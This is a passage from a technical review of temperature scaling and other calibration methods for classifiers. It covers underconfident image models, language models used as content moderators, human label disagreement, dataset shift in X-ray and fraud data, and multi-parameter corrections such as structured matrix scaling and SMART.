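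The bounds also take the target confidence as given. They show that inputs with different margins need different temperatures to reach the same confidence, but a calibrated network should usually be more confident at larger margins. If accuracy rises with the margin so that it matches the confidence a single T gives at each margin, that T suits every input, as in the ordinary CIFAR-100 network. The bounds don't include accuracy, so they can't determine whether T should vary with the margin.

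### Underconfident image models

Many recent image models are underconfident on the kind of data they were trained on. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer ImageNet models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones (a Swin Transformer, a Vision Transformer and a ResNet). The newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4%. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%.

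A single temperature corrected most of this error, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6%. The Vision Transformer started with a lower ECE than ConvNeXt, at 3.8%, but ended with a slightly higher one, at 2.1%. The Swin Transformer improved little. More flexible corrections did better than a single temperature on all six models. Again, the size of the initial error poorly predicted how much remained after scaling.

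Underconfidence can also come from how a model computes its scores. CLIP, which matches images to text, uses cosine similarities as scores, and these lie between −1 and 1. With 100 classes, softmax applied directly to such scores cannot give a confidence above 7%. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, found nearly uniform predictions of this kind and rescaled them with a single temperature.

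The same model can be underconfident on one group of inputs and overconfident on another. Hekler and colleagues also tested the models on ImageNet images with 19 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. EVA's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so its underconfidence shrank at first. A temperature fitted on clean images raises EVA's confidence, which increased ECE on badly corrupted images by 1.8 percentage points at the fourth level and 3.4 at the fifth.

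One temperature can work well even on strongly overconfident networks when the calibration and test images are difficult in the same way. Guo, Tao and colleagues measured ECE before and after scaling on the most severely corrupted ImageNet images and on sketches of ImageNet objects. The temperatures must have been fitted on similar images, because a temperature suited to clean photographs could not have reduced ECE as much as they measured.

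| Network | Corrupted photographs: ECE before and after | Sketches: ECE before and after |
|--|--|--|
| ResNet-50 | 13.8%, 2.0% | 22.3%, 2.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 12.6%, 1.6% | 20.1%, 1.7% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 12.0%, 5.8% | 24.6%, 6.5% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 8.3%, 5.2% | 16.6%, 5.8% |

A single temperature removed almost all of the overconfidence in the two convolutional networks, the ResNet and the DenseNet, even where it was 20 percentage points or more. The two transformers still had an ECE of 5 to 7% after scaling. ViT-B/16 began with less error than the ResNet in both columns and ended with more, so its remaining error reflects how its miscalibration varies between inputs, not how large it was at the start.

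### Groups that create the appearance of a problem

How inputs are grouped can produce overconfidence and underconfidence. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, calculated a signed calibration error for each class, positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. On ImageNet, one temperature lowered a Vision Transformer's ordinary ECE from 2.2% to 0.9% but raised its average calibration error by class from 13.4% to 14.0%. They conclude that one temperature cannot suit classes that need opposite corrections.

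However, they grouped images by true class, which is unknown when the model makes a prediction. Suppose a model labels 1,000 blurred pictures "cat" with confidence 0.8, and 800 of them are cats and 200 are dogs. The model is perfectly calibrated on these pictures, but grouping by true class makes it look underconfident by 20 points on the cats, which it always gets right, and overconfident by 80 points on the dogs, which it always gets wrong. The average error is then 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 32%, whereas grouping by predicted class gives an error of zero. Much of the 14% may therefore come from the grouping, although some classes may still need different temperatures.

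Another result from Ao and colleagues looks like a failure to fit the temperature properly. An EfficientNet had an ECE of 14.5% before scaling and 14.4% afterwards, and the signed scores show that it was still strongly underconfident. Lowering T raises confidence on every input, so some lower temperature would have brought average confidence up to accuracy. In other underconfident models, a single temperature greatly reduced the error. For a Swin Transformer, it cut the ECE from 8.7% to 2.1% and the error by true class from 18.5% to 14.1%.

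### Language models as content moderators

Post-training, which teaches a language model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, often makes the model overconfident. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured this overconfidence in six instruction-tuned models used as content moderators. Each model decided whether to flag each of about 1,400 items, half harmful and half benign, from seven safety benchmarks. The model's confidence was the probability of its chosen answer when only "flag" and "do not flag" were possible.

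Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The last two columns below, calculated from the error rates Hu reports, give each model's accuracy when it flags an item and when it doesn't.

| Model | T | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy when flagging | Accuracy when passing |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 82% | 63% |
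| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 83% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% | 77% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% | 83% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% | 52% | 66% |

These temperatures are large, and most of them worked well. A single temperature per model reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With about 700 test items, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 2 to 3%, so four or five of the six models ended fairly close to the lowest ECE measurable on this test.

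Llama-3.1 is the exception. It flagged 85% of benign items and 92% of harmful ones, so its flags were right only slightly more than half the time. Such a model has an offset in its logits that favours one answer. Dividing the logits by T shrinks the offset and the rest of the signal by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. The intercept in Cox's logistic recalibration could remove the offset, but it would also change some of the model's decisions.

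The size of T was a poor guide to how well a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B needed T = 8.1, but when Hu withheld the least confident half of its answers, its error rate fell from 20.5% to 8.4%. OLMo-2 needed only T = 2.7, and its error rate fell from 32.2% to 24.7%.

### Differences between tasks in language models

Calibration can be good on average across seven benchmarks but vary widely between them. Before scaling, OLMo-2's ECE was 3.9% on Aegis, a set of safe and unsafe interactions, but 44.6% on BeaverTails, which pairs prompts with responses. On Aegis, the model was right about 69% of the time and its confidence needed little correction. On BeaverTails, it missed 94% of harmful items and was right about half the time. Confidence in a two-option answer cannot go below 50%, so matching average confidence to accuracy on BeaverTails would take an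 almost infinite temperature. The pooled temperature of 2.7 is therefore too high for Aegis and far too low for BeaverTails.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from four models trained on human preferences and tested on multiple-choice questions from four exam-style collections. One experiment set the temperature using 1,000 questions of the same kind, and the other used Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. The ECE before scaling is from the second experiment, but each model's accuracy was the same in both.

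| Model | Before scaling | T from similar questions | T from Alpaca |
|--|--|--|--|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8% | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8% | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 27.4% |

A single temperature fitted on matched questions again worked well, even though the questions ranged from medicine to school science. It cut Mistral's ECE from 33.5% to 5.6%. The temperature fitted on Alpaca worked almost as well as the matched one for OLMo-2, but it barely helped Mistral and worsened the calibration of the other two models.

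Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the right temperature depends on the domain. The change of format may also have contributed, because Alpaca's answers are free text and a model may be more or less overconfident about the next word than about options A to D.

Overconfidence in post-trained language models therefore varies with the input, at least between benchmarks. It is less clear how much it varies within a benchmark, because neither study fitted a separate temperature to each group of inputs, unlike Yun and colleagues' work on images. Hu has released each model's decision and confidence on every item, so anyone could fit separate temperatures by benchmark or by margin without querying the models again.

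## Calibration data that lack the uncertainty met in use

A fitted temperature reflects only the uncertainty in its calibration set. If the labels don't record disagreement between people, or the inputs are easier than those the network later receives, the temperature is usually too low, however many examples the set contains.

### Majority labels

Many datasets collect several opinions on each input and keep only the most common answer. Suppose a two-class network has a logit margin of 6 on each of 1,000 pictures. People agree about 800 of the pictures and split 70 to 30 on the other 200. The network matches the majority on all the ambiguous pictures and on 780 of the clear ones. Its accuracy against majority labels is 98%, which gives T = 6 / log(980/20) = 1.54. But a randomly chosen person would agree with it only 92% of the time (780 + 140 out of 1,000), which gives T = 2.46. With majority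 labels, the network counts as correct on every ambiguous picture, even though a person would agree with it only 70% of the time. These pictures therefore lower T, much as a calibration set without errors does.

Checking calibration against the same majority labels would not reveal the problem. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated three clusters of points, one of which had an ambiguous label, 70% one class and 30% another. They used the majority labels both to train a small network and to fit its temperature. The fitted temperature, T = 0.62, made the network more confident. ECE against majority labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, but ECE against labels drawn at random from the true mixture rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

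### Fitting to human label distributions

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Wisdom Dogah measured the effect on two real datasets, CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI. CIFAR-10H adds about 51 human labels to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI has 100 human judgments per sentence pair on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. It has two parts, one drawn from SNLI and the other from MNLI. Dogah tested three ResNets on CIFAR-10H and three BERT-family language models on each part of ChaosNLI, for nine combinations in total.

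For each one, Dogah fitted a temperature to single labels on a separate validation set and another to the human label distributions on half of the test set, then compared the two on the other half. The second temperature was higher in all nine combinations, by a factor of 1.26 to 1.32 on images and about 2.2 to 3.5 on text. In the table, the Brier score compares the model's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each answer, so a perfect match scores zero.

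| Model and data | Accuracy | ECE against majority labels: T from single labels, T from distributions | Brier score against people: T from single labels, T from distributions |
|--|--|--|--|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 89% | 2.0%, 2.2% | 0.139, 0.136 |
| DistilBERT, SNLI part | 75% | 9.1%, 13.0% | 0.184, 0.140 |
| BERT-large, SNLI part | 53% | 15.5%, 6.0% | 0.318, 0.265 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI part | 50% | 24.1%, 4.1% | 0.302, 0.169 |
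| BERT-large, MNLI part | 52% | 14.9%, 5.4% | 0.232, 0.158 |

Fitting to single labels worsened the Brier score in all nine combinations, by 0.002 to 0.134. The effect was tiny on images, where people rarely disagree, and much larger on text.

Hidden disagreement does not explain all of the loss on text. If it did, a temperature fitted to single labels would suit majority labels, but on the MNLI part it left an ECE of 15 to 24% against them, compared with 4 to 5% for the temperature fitted to distributions. This is probably because the inputs changed along with the labels, since the validation set held ordinary sentence pairs and ChaosNLI concentrates on ambiguous ones. Dogah also used NLL for one fit and the Brier score for the other. Hidden disagreement alone would make each temperature do better on the kind of label it was fitted to, and only DistilBERT on the SNLI part clearly shows this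 pattern.

All three models got only 50 to 53% of the MNLI part right, which Dogah calls near chance and treats as inconclusive about model size. Random guessing among three answers would get 33%, so "near chance" is too strong unless one answer dominates. The evidence that larger models lose more is also weak on the SNLI part. As model size increased, the loss rose from 0.045 to 0.050 to 0.053, but accuracy also fell from 75% to 53%, and the last increase in loss is smaller than the variation between training runs.

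Dogah repeated the comparison with isotonic regression, which replaces the single temperature with a flexible rising curve for each class. The loss appeared again in all nine combinations, and on text it was slightly larger than with temperature scaling, so the added flexibility did not make up for unsuitable calibration data. Because both methods used the same two calibration sets, we cannot tell from this result how much of the loss came from the labels and how much from the inputs.

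Tao and colleagues separated them by fitting both temperatures on the same inputs. They fitted on half of each dataset, tested on the other half, and measured ECE against a randomly drawn annotator's answer.

| Network and data | No scaling | T from majority labels | T from all annotators | T from one random annotator per input |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
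| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10H | 5.0% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| RoBERTa-Large, ChaosNLI | 27.8% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| DeBERTa-v3, ChaosNLI | 36.0% | 11.6% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

For the ResNet-50, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with labels from all annotators. Majority labels alone therefore cause overconfidence, although the temperature fitted to them still removed about two-thirds of the error on ChaosNLI. Letting the temperature vary with each input's margin and confidence, without changing the labels, gave an ECE of 4.4% for the ResNet-50 and 11.4% for RoBERTa-Large, slightly worse than a single temperature.

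In practice, the last column means that one randomly chosen opinion per input works as well as the full distribution, because the expected NLL of a random opinion equals the NLL against the full distribution. A project with a budget for 5,000 opinions should therefore collect one on each of 5,000 inputs rather than take a majority vote of five on each of 1,000.

Tao and colleagues also propose a method for data that keep only the majority labels. It smooths each label by the average probability that the network assigns to classes other than the majority class. This reduced ECE by 9 to 77% in all eight of their combinations of network and data. But the amount of smoothing depends on the network's own confidence, which is not evidence of how often people disagree. On data with little disagreement, the method could easily overshoot, as label smoothing did in the ImageNet experiment described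 earlier.

### Agreement with people and being right

Whether a temperature should follow human disagreement depends on what the confidence is meant to predict. A blurred CIFAR-10 photograph shows a definite object even if people can't make it out, so a network that recognises the object more reliably than people do would be underconfident if its confidence matched their level of agreement. For sentence pairs, there may be no fact beyond what readers judge, so the distribution of their answers is the natural target. Medical images can be either kind of case, depending on whether a later test settles the diagnosis.

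Temperature scaling can also lower a model's ECE while moving its probabilities further from the annotators' distributions, or do the reverse. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports both effects on subjective language tasks. One model needed a temperature of 2.0, which cut its ECE from 19.3% to 7.9% but increased its distance from the annotators' distributions from 0.490 to 0.528, on a measure that is zero for a perfect match. Another model, trained on the annotators' distributions, had a fitted temperature of 0.70, which reduced this distance from 0.534 to 0.482 but raised its ECE slightly, from 8.5% to 9.5%. Human disagreement therefore does not always require a higher temperature.

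### From one hospital to another

Even perfect labels do not help if the inputs in use differ from those in the calibration set. In the first large study of this problem, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues rotated and shifted handwritten digits, and applied 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. Calibration worsened as the corruption grew, with every method they used to estimate uncertainty.

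Hekler and colleagues found that corrections fitted on clean images still improved calibration at the two mildest levels of corruption, but scaling worsened it on badly corrupted images. The advantage of flexible corrections over temperature scaling shrank as corruption increased.

Testing on images from a different hospital system is more realistic. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) used CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, to train two networks to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They fitted a temperature for each finding on 202 CheXpert validation images, then applied it to about 1,700 to 1,800 images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system.

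| Network and finding | T | ECE before and after | Brier score before and after | Confidence on errors before and after |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.81 | 2.2%, 2.8% | 0.049, 0.050 | 0.83, 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, effusion | 0.75 | 18.1%, 18.1% | 0.182, 0.187 | 0.72, 0.76 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.82 | 4.9%, 4.6% | 0.057, 0.057 | 0.79, 0.82 |
| DenseNet-121, effusion | 0.76 | 10.0%, 10.5% | 0.159, 0.162 | 0.70, 0.74 |

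All four temperatures were below 1 because the networks looked underconfident on the CheXpert images. Average confidence on errors then rose in all four cases on MIMIC-CXR. Any temperature below 1 raises confidence on every prediction, right or wrong, so this rise was expected, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a systematic harm. ECE changed by at most 0.6 percentage points and the Brier score never improved, so the MIMIC-CXR results gave no evidence that the extra confidence was justified.

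The calibration set was also very small for a rare condition, since only about 3.5% of its images, or roughly seven, showed a pneumothorax. Findings marked "uncertain" were counted as present in training, but images with such findings were left out of the MIMIC-CXR test. This difference may have made the predicted probabilities of disease too high for the test set, and no temperature can correct that error.

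### When a class becomes rarer

A change in how common each class is calls for an offset in the log-odds, and dividing by T cannot provide one. Suppose a fraud detector is calibrated when 11.6% of transactions are fraudulent, and the rate then falls to 0.3%. If fraudulent and legitimate transactions each look the same as before, Bayes' rule divides the odds of fraud by the same factor for every transaction:

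(0.116 / 0.884) / (0.003 / 0.997) ≈ 44

A transaction that had a 50% chance of being fraudulent now has a 2.2% chance, and one that had a 90% chance now has a 17% chance. Temperature scaling leaves the model's estimate for the first at 50% and can't lower its estimate for the second below 50%.

*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) tests fraud detectors on Bitcoin transactions from 49 periods of about two weeks each. The networks were trained on the first 34 periods, where 11.6% of labelled transactions were fraudulent. In the remaining periods, the rate ranged from 0.3% to 14.7%. Maganti fitted temperatures between 0.92 and 1.04 for four versions of the detector. Scaling hardly changed their expected calibration error (ECE), which ranged from 17.3 to 28.4% before and from 17.5 to 28.2% after. The fitted temperature can therefore be close to 1 even when calibration is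 very poor.

Maganti attributes the failure to the falling fraud rate, but the weighted training loss may also have contributed. It counted each fraudulent transaction about 4.3 times as heavily as a legitimate one. Such weighting leads a network to inflate the odds of fraud by that factor even if the fraud rate never changes, and temperature scaling can't undo this either.

The frauds themselves also seem to have changed. One detector caught an average of 54% of frauds in periods 35 to 42, but only 9% in periods 43 to 49. A lower fraud rate alone would not change this share at a fixed threshold. In the final period the fraud rate was back to 11.8%, but the detector caught only 4% of frauds. An offset for the new rate would have improved the probabilities without restoring the detector's ability to find fraud.

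### A hundred labels from the new data

The obvious remedy is to refit the temperature on the new data, and results from a document-reading system show how much this helps. The system in *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a commercial model to extract values such as names and dates from a scanned form. A smaller model then marks where each value appears on the page. A third, very small network estimates one probability that the value is right and another that the marked location is right.

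Harikrishnan and colleagues trained the small network on two collections of documents and tested it on two unfamiliar kinds of form. They then fitted a temperature on 100 labelled fields from the new forms. Fitting the temperature lowered ECE in all eight settings, by 0.4 to 15.9 percentage points, but ECE was still between 6.9% and 35.4%, compared with 2.6% to 5.3% on familiar documents.

On registration forms, one version of the system gave 67% of extracted values a probability below 0.5 of being correct, but the published precision and coverage figures imply that about 80% of those values were correct. No temperature can raise these probabilities past 0.5, and this limit alone leaves an ECE of about 20 percentage points. An added constant could raise them, and here it would not change any extracted value.

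The same number of labels can also improve error discrimination if they are used to retrain the small network instead of only fitting a temperature. With about 120 labelled fields, AUROC for the marked locations rose from 0.64 to 0.91 on one kind of form and from 0.68 to 0.83 on the other. For the extracted values, AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.80 on the first kind of form but fell from 0.84 to 0.75 on the second. Retraining on so few labels can therefore damage a ranking that already works. Temperature scaling avoids this risk when there are two outcomes, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

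### What a calibration set needs

The ideal calibration set is a random sample of the inputs the network will receive, with each class as common as it will be in use. Its labels should match what the confidence is meant to predict, whether that is the true class or the class a person would choose. The network must also misclassify enough of these inputs for the temperature to be estimated.

The mix of easy and hard inputs in the calibration set matters only when the two kinds need different temperatures. If one temperature calibrates both, any mix gives that temperature in a large enough sample. Otherwise the mix determines which inputs end up miscalibrated. Suppose a two-class network is right on 98% of clear photographs, at a margin of 8, and on 70% of blurred ones, at a margin of 5. The clear photographs need a temperature of 2.06 and the blurred ones 5.90. The table shows the effect of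 increasing the share of blurred photographs in the calibration set. The last column assumes that half the photographs in use are blurred.

| Blurred share of calibration set | Fitted T | Confidence on clear photographs (98% right) | Confidence on blurred photographs (70% right) | ECE in use |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0% | 2.06 | 98% | 92% | 11% |
| 10% | 2.38 | 97% | 89% | 10% |
| 50% | 3.44 | 91% | 81% | 9% |
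| 100% | 5.90 | 80% | 70% | 9% |

Adding blurred photographs to the calibration set mostly moves the calibration error from hard inputs to easy ones, and total ECE barely falls. This may still be worthwhile, because overconfidence on hard inputs often does more harm than underconfidence on easy ones. When half the set is blurred, NLL in use is 14% lower than with clear photographs alone. If the blurred photographs had a margin of 1.74 instead of 5, a temperature of 2.06 would suit both groups, and adding the blurred ones would do no harm.

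### Adding corrupted or unrelated images

In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) made ten versions of the calibration images, adding noise so that accuracy fell in equal steps from its normal level to chance, and fitted one temperature to all of them. They then measured ECE on other kinds of distortion, such as rotation and blur, at strengths from none to extreme.

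| Network and data | No scaling | T from clean images | T from noisy images |
|--|--|--|--|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 20.2% | 17.6% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 13.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 5.7% | 4.5% | 9.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | 9.2% | 13.5% | 7.4% |

The noisy calibration set gave a lower average ECE for nine of eleven networks, including all four on CIFAR-10. But on undistorted ImageNet images, it raised ECE to about the level of an unscaled network. Isotonic regression fitted to the same noisy images avoided most of this increase. Tomani and colleagues suggest that a single parameter is not expressive enough to calibrate both clean and badly distorted images.

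The added images do not have to resemble those in the task. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes in the data, such as new mammography scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. To each calibration set they added photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the original images, and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration on the changed data in all eight tasks, but it worsened calibration on the original kind of data in several of them, sometimes substantially.

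Much of the effect comes from the labels, because the best temperature for an image labelled with equal probabilities for all classes is infinite, so every texture raises the fitted T. Adding 100 textures with a margin of 5 to the 1,000 clear photographs from the example above raises it from 2.06 to 2.59. The higher T makes the network less confident on every image, which helps when the new data are harder and the network is overconfident on them, even though the textures contain no information about a new scanner or stain. This fits the finding that textures helped even on medical images, which look nothing like them. It may also explain why Roschewitz and colleagues advise against the method for ensembles, since averaging several models already tends to lower confidence.

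Pooling real data from several sources is less arbitrary. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) describes a baseline that fits one temperature to labelled examples from several related domains. The rationale is that the pool is more likely than the training domain to resemble the new data. The fitted temperature is still a compromise between domains that may need different temperatures.

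*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) chooses a temperature for each batch of new data, which avoids compromising on a single temperature for all of it. The method corrupts the calibration set at several intensities and fits a temperature to each version. For each unlabelled batch, it finds the version whose average confidence is closest to the batch's and uses that version's temperature. Clean batches can therefore get a lower temperature than corrupted ones.

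Matching by average confidence works only if confidence falls as inputs get harder, which widely separated logits can prevent. The small vision-language model described earlier had nearly the same average stated confidence in every image condition, even where its accuracy fell sharply. Matching by average confidence could not distinguish those conditions, so choosing a suitable temperature would require some labels from the new data.

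## Corrections that use more than one temperature

A correction with more parameters can treat classes differently, or change the shape of the relationship between margin and confidence, whereas temperature scaling only rescales the margin. It still gives inputs with the same logits the same confidence, even if some are harder to classify than others. The table compares the main corrections. In it, z is an input's vector of logits, zₖ is the logit of class k, m is the margin and K is the number of classes.

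| Correction | Logits after correction | Parameters | With 1,000 classes | Can it change predictions? |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Temperature scaling | zₖ / T | 1 | 1 | No |
| One temperature per class | zₖ / Tₖ | K | 1,000 | Yes |
| Vector scaling | vₖzₖ + bₖ | 2K | 2,000 | Yes |
| Matrix scaling | Wz + b | K² + K | 1,001,000 | Yes |
| Softplus map | g(zₖ) | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | No |
| SMART | zₖ / T(m) | 49 | 49 | No |

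Dirichlet calibration has the same form as matrix scaling, but it takes log-probabilities as input and penalises large offsets and large weights between different classes.

### Separate corrections for each class

The offsets in vector and matrix scaling can correct a bias towards one class, which no temperature can do. In the earlier fraud example, adding −3.8 to the fraud logit divides the odds of fraud by 44, as the lower fraud rate requires. But both methods are linear in the logits, so neither can fit the earlier plateau example, where accuracy is 90% at every margin.

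Using different temperatures for different classes can also change predictions. If "cat" has a logit of 4 and a temperature of 2, and "dog" has a logit of 3 and a temperature of 1, the scaled logits are 2 and 3, and the prediction switches to "dog". Guo, Tao and colleagues found that using one temperature per class lowered the accuracy of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet from 81.1% to 79.6%. On severely corrupted images, though, it raised the accuracy of all five networks they tested by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

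The larger problem is overfitting. As *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) points out, a calibration set of 25,000 ImageNet images has only 25 examples of each class. Matrix scaling would have to estimate about a million parameters from those images.

### Structured matrix scaling

In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues argue that even simple data can need more than temperature scaling. Suppose a two-class network has a single logit, with positive values favouring "cat". The logit is normally distributed for each class, with mean 4 and standard deviation 2 for cats, and mean −4 and standard deviation 4 for dogs. If cats and dogs are equally common, the chance of a cat is 94% at a logit of 4 and 96% at 8, but only 67% at 12. This is because the logits of dogs vary more, so the share of dogs rises at very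 high logits.

The true log-odds in this example are a quadratic function of the logit. With K classes, a full quadratic correction would need K³ + K² + K parameters, or about a million for 100 classes, so Berta and colleagues use matrix scaling instead and control its overfitting in two steps.

They first apply ordinary temperature scaling, which brings the logits of different networks to a common scale. Without this step, a penalty on the weights would restrain a network with widely separated logits too little, because a tiny change in a weight would move its probabilities a long way. They then fit a matrix that starts as the identity, with separate penalties on the class multipliers, the weights between classes and the offsets. Each penalty has the strength

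λ × (number of parameters in the group)^ρ / n^τ,

where n is the number of calibration examples and λ, ρ and τ are constants. With all three set to 1, 100 classes and 5,000 examples, the strength is 0.02 for the class multipliers and 1.98 for the weights between classes. The correction therefore stays close to temperature scaling when data are scarce and becomes more flexible as they accumulate.

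Berta and colleagues tested the method on 65 tabular datasets, with seven kinds of model and three splits of each dataset. The table shows the average change in test scores, where negative values are improvements.

| Correction | Brier score | NLL |
|--|--|--|
| Temperature scaling, original code | +0.0112 | +0.0278 |
| Temperature scaling, their code | −0.0024 | −0.0148 |
| Vector scaling | −0.0032 | −0.0053 |
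| Structured vector scaling | −0.0034 | −0.0174 |
| Matrix scaling | +0.0018 | +0.0642 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0023 | −0.0089 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0046 | −0.0210 |

Structured matrix scaling beat every other method by a statistically significant margin. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Dirichlet calibration, because its penalties were fixed to save time, whereas its inventors recommend tuning them on each dataset.

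The first row reflects a convergence fault in the original code of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, which they fixed after Berta and colleagues reported it. The fault makes it more likely that poorly fitted temperatures explain the odd results in Chidambaram and Ge's experiments, which followed the same implementation. It also means that some published gains over temperature scaling may be gains over a badly fitted temperature.

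With a proper fit, the extra parameters added little for deep image networks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a single temperature reduced NLL by 94 to 99% as much as structured matrix scaling did for all eight modern networks. For LeNet, a small 1990s design, it achieved only 29% and 49% of the reduction on the two datasets. On CIFAR-100, plain matrix scaling raised NLL by 8 to 38, and Dirichlet calibration raised it by 0.2 to 1.2.

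### Fitting confidence instead of all the probabilities

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* replaces NLL with a loss that depends only on the scaled confidence c and whether the prediction is correct. The loss is −log c for a correct prediction and −log(1 − c) for an error. With two classes this is the same as NLL, but with many classes it optimizes confidence directly. The study also adds a penalty that keeps the multipliers in vector scaling close to 1.

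| Networks and data | No scaling | One T, NLL | One T, new loss | Vector scaling, NLL | Vector scaling, new loss and penalty |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Convolutional networks, CIFAR-100 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| ResNets, ImageNet | 15.3% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Vision transformers, ImageNet | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| MobileNetV3, ImageNet-21K (10,450 classes) | 12.3% | 8.7% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 2.4% |

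All values are ECE. Changing the loss used to fit a single temperature lowered ECE in every row. The penalised form of vector scaling lowered it further, but on ImageNet it needed about 15,000 calibration images to beat a single temperature fitted with the same loss.

Histogram binning gave the lowest ECE. It replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on the calibration set. Applied to confidence alone, it reached an ECE of about 0.5% on ImageNet without changing any predictions. However, all predictions in a bin receive the same confidence, so they can no longer be ranked by confidence. The study therefore recommends temperature scaling or isotonic regression when the ranking matters.

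### Nonlinear maps of the logits

Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, keep the number of parameters small by applying the same curve to every logit:

g(z) = −(c/a) × log(1 + exp(−a(z − b)))

For logits far below *b*, the curve is almost a straight line with slope *c*, so it acts like a temperature of 1/*c*. Above *b*, it flattens at a rate set by *a*, which compresses the differences between large logits. The curve always rises, so it never changes the predicted class.

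In the plateau example, suppose the winning logit is 4 or 12, the losing logit is 0, and accuracy is 90% in both cases. The best single temperature gives confidences of 73% and 96%. The curve with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1 gives 88% and 89%, which are both closer to the accuracy. But unlike temperature scaling, the curve depends on the absolute size of the logits. If they are 2 and −2 instead of 4 and 0, the confidence rises from 88% to 97%, although the margin is the same.

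Qian and colleagues tested three versions on five networks trained on CIFAR-100, using 8,000 images for calibration and 2,000 for testing. One fixed c at 1, one fitted all three parameters freely, and one set c to the slope found by temperature scaling before fitting a and b. All three had lower ECE than temperature scaling on every network, and the freely fitted one had no clear advantage over the other two. The experiment isn't typical of ordinary use because each prediction came from a single run with random parts of the network switched off.

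The versions differed more on images unlike the training data. Qian and colleagues measured how well entropy distinguished CIFAR-100 images from house numbers and photographs of classrooms. The version tied to the fitted temperature did about as well as temperature scaling, while the other two did clearly worse. On one network, the freely fitted curve made predictions more certain for 60% of the house numbers, though none of them belonged to a class the network was trained on. A better fit on data like the training set can therefore make a network more confident on inputs where it should be less confident.

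### Temperatures that depend on the input

Another approach replaces T with a function of the input. Predictions do not change, because all of an input's logits are still divided by the same positive number. In parameterized temperature scaling, a small neural network computes the temperature from the logits. Adaptive temperature scaling also estimates a temperature for each input. The method of Yun and colleagues, described earlier for networks that learn classes in sequence, sorts images into any number of groups, each with its own temperature. It chooses an image's group using the image's margin, its class probabilities and the total probability on old and new classes. The method learns the groups from half of the calibration images and refits each group's temperature on the other half.

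SMART, the method of Guo, Tao and colleagues, uses only the margin. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the margin m of each calibration example.
2. Feed m into a network with one hidden layer of 16 units, which outputs a positive temperature T(m). The network has 16 + 16 weights and offsets in the hidden layer and 16 + 1 in the output, 49 in total.
3. Divide the example's logits by T(m) and calculate its new confidence.
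4. Spread each prediction over 15 overlapping confidence bins, giving most weight to the nearest ones, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin.
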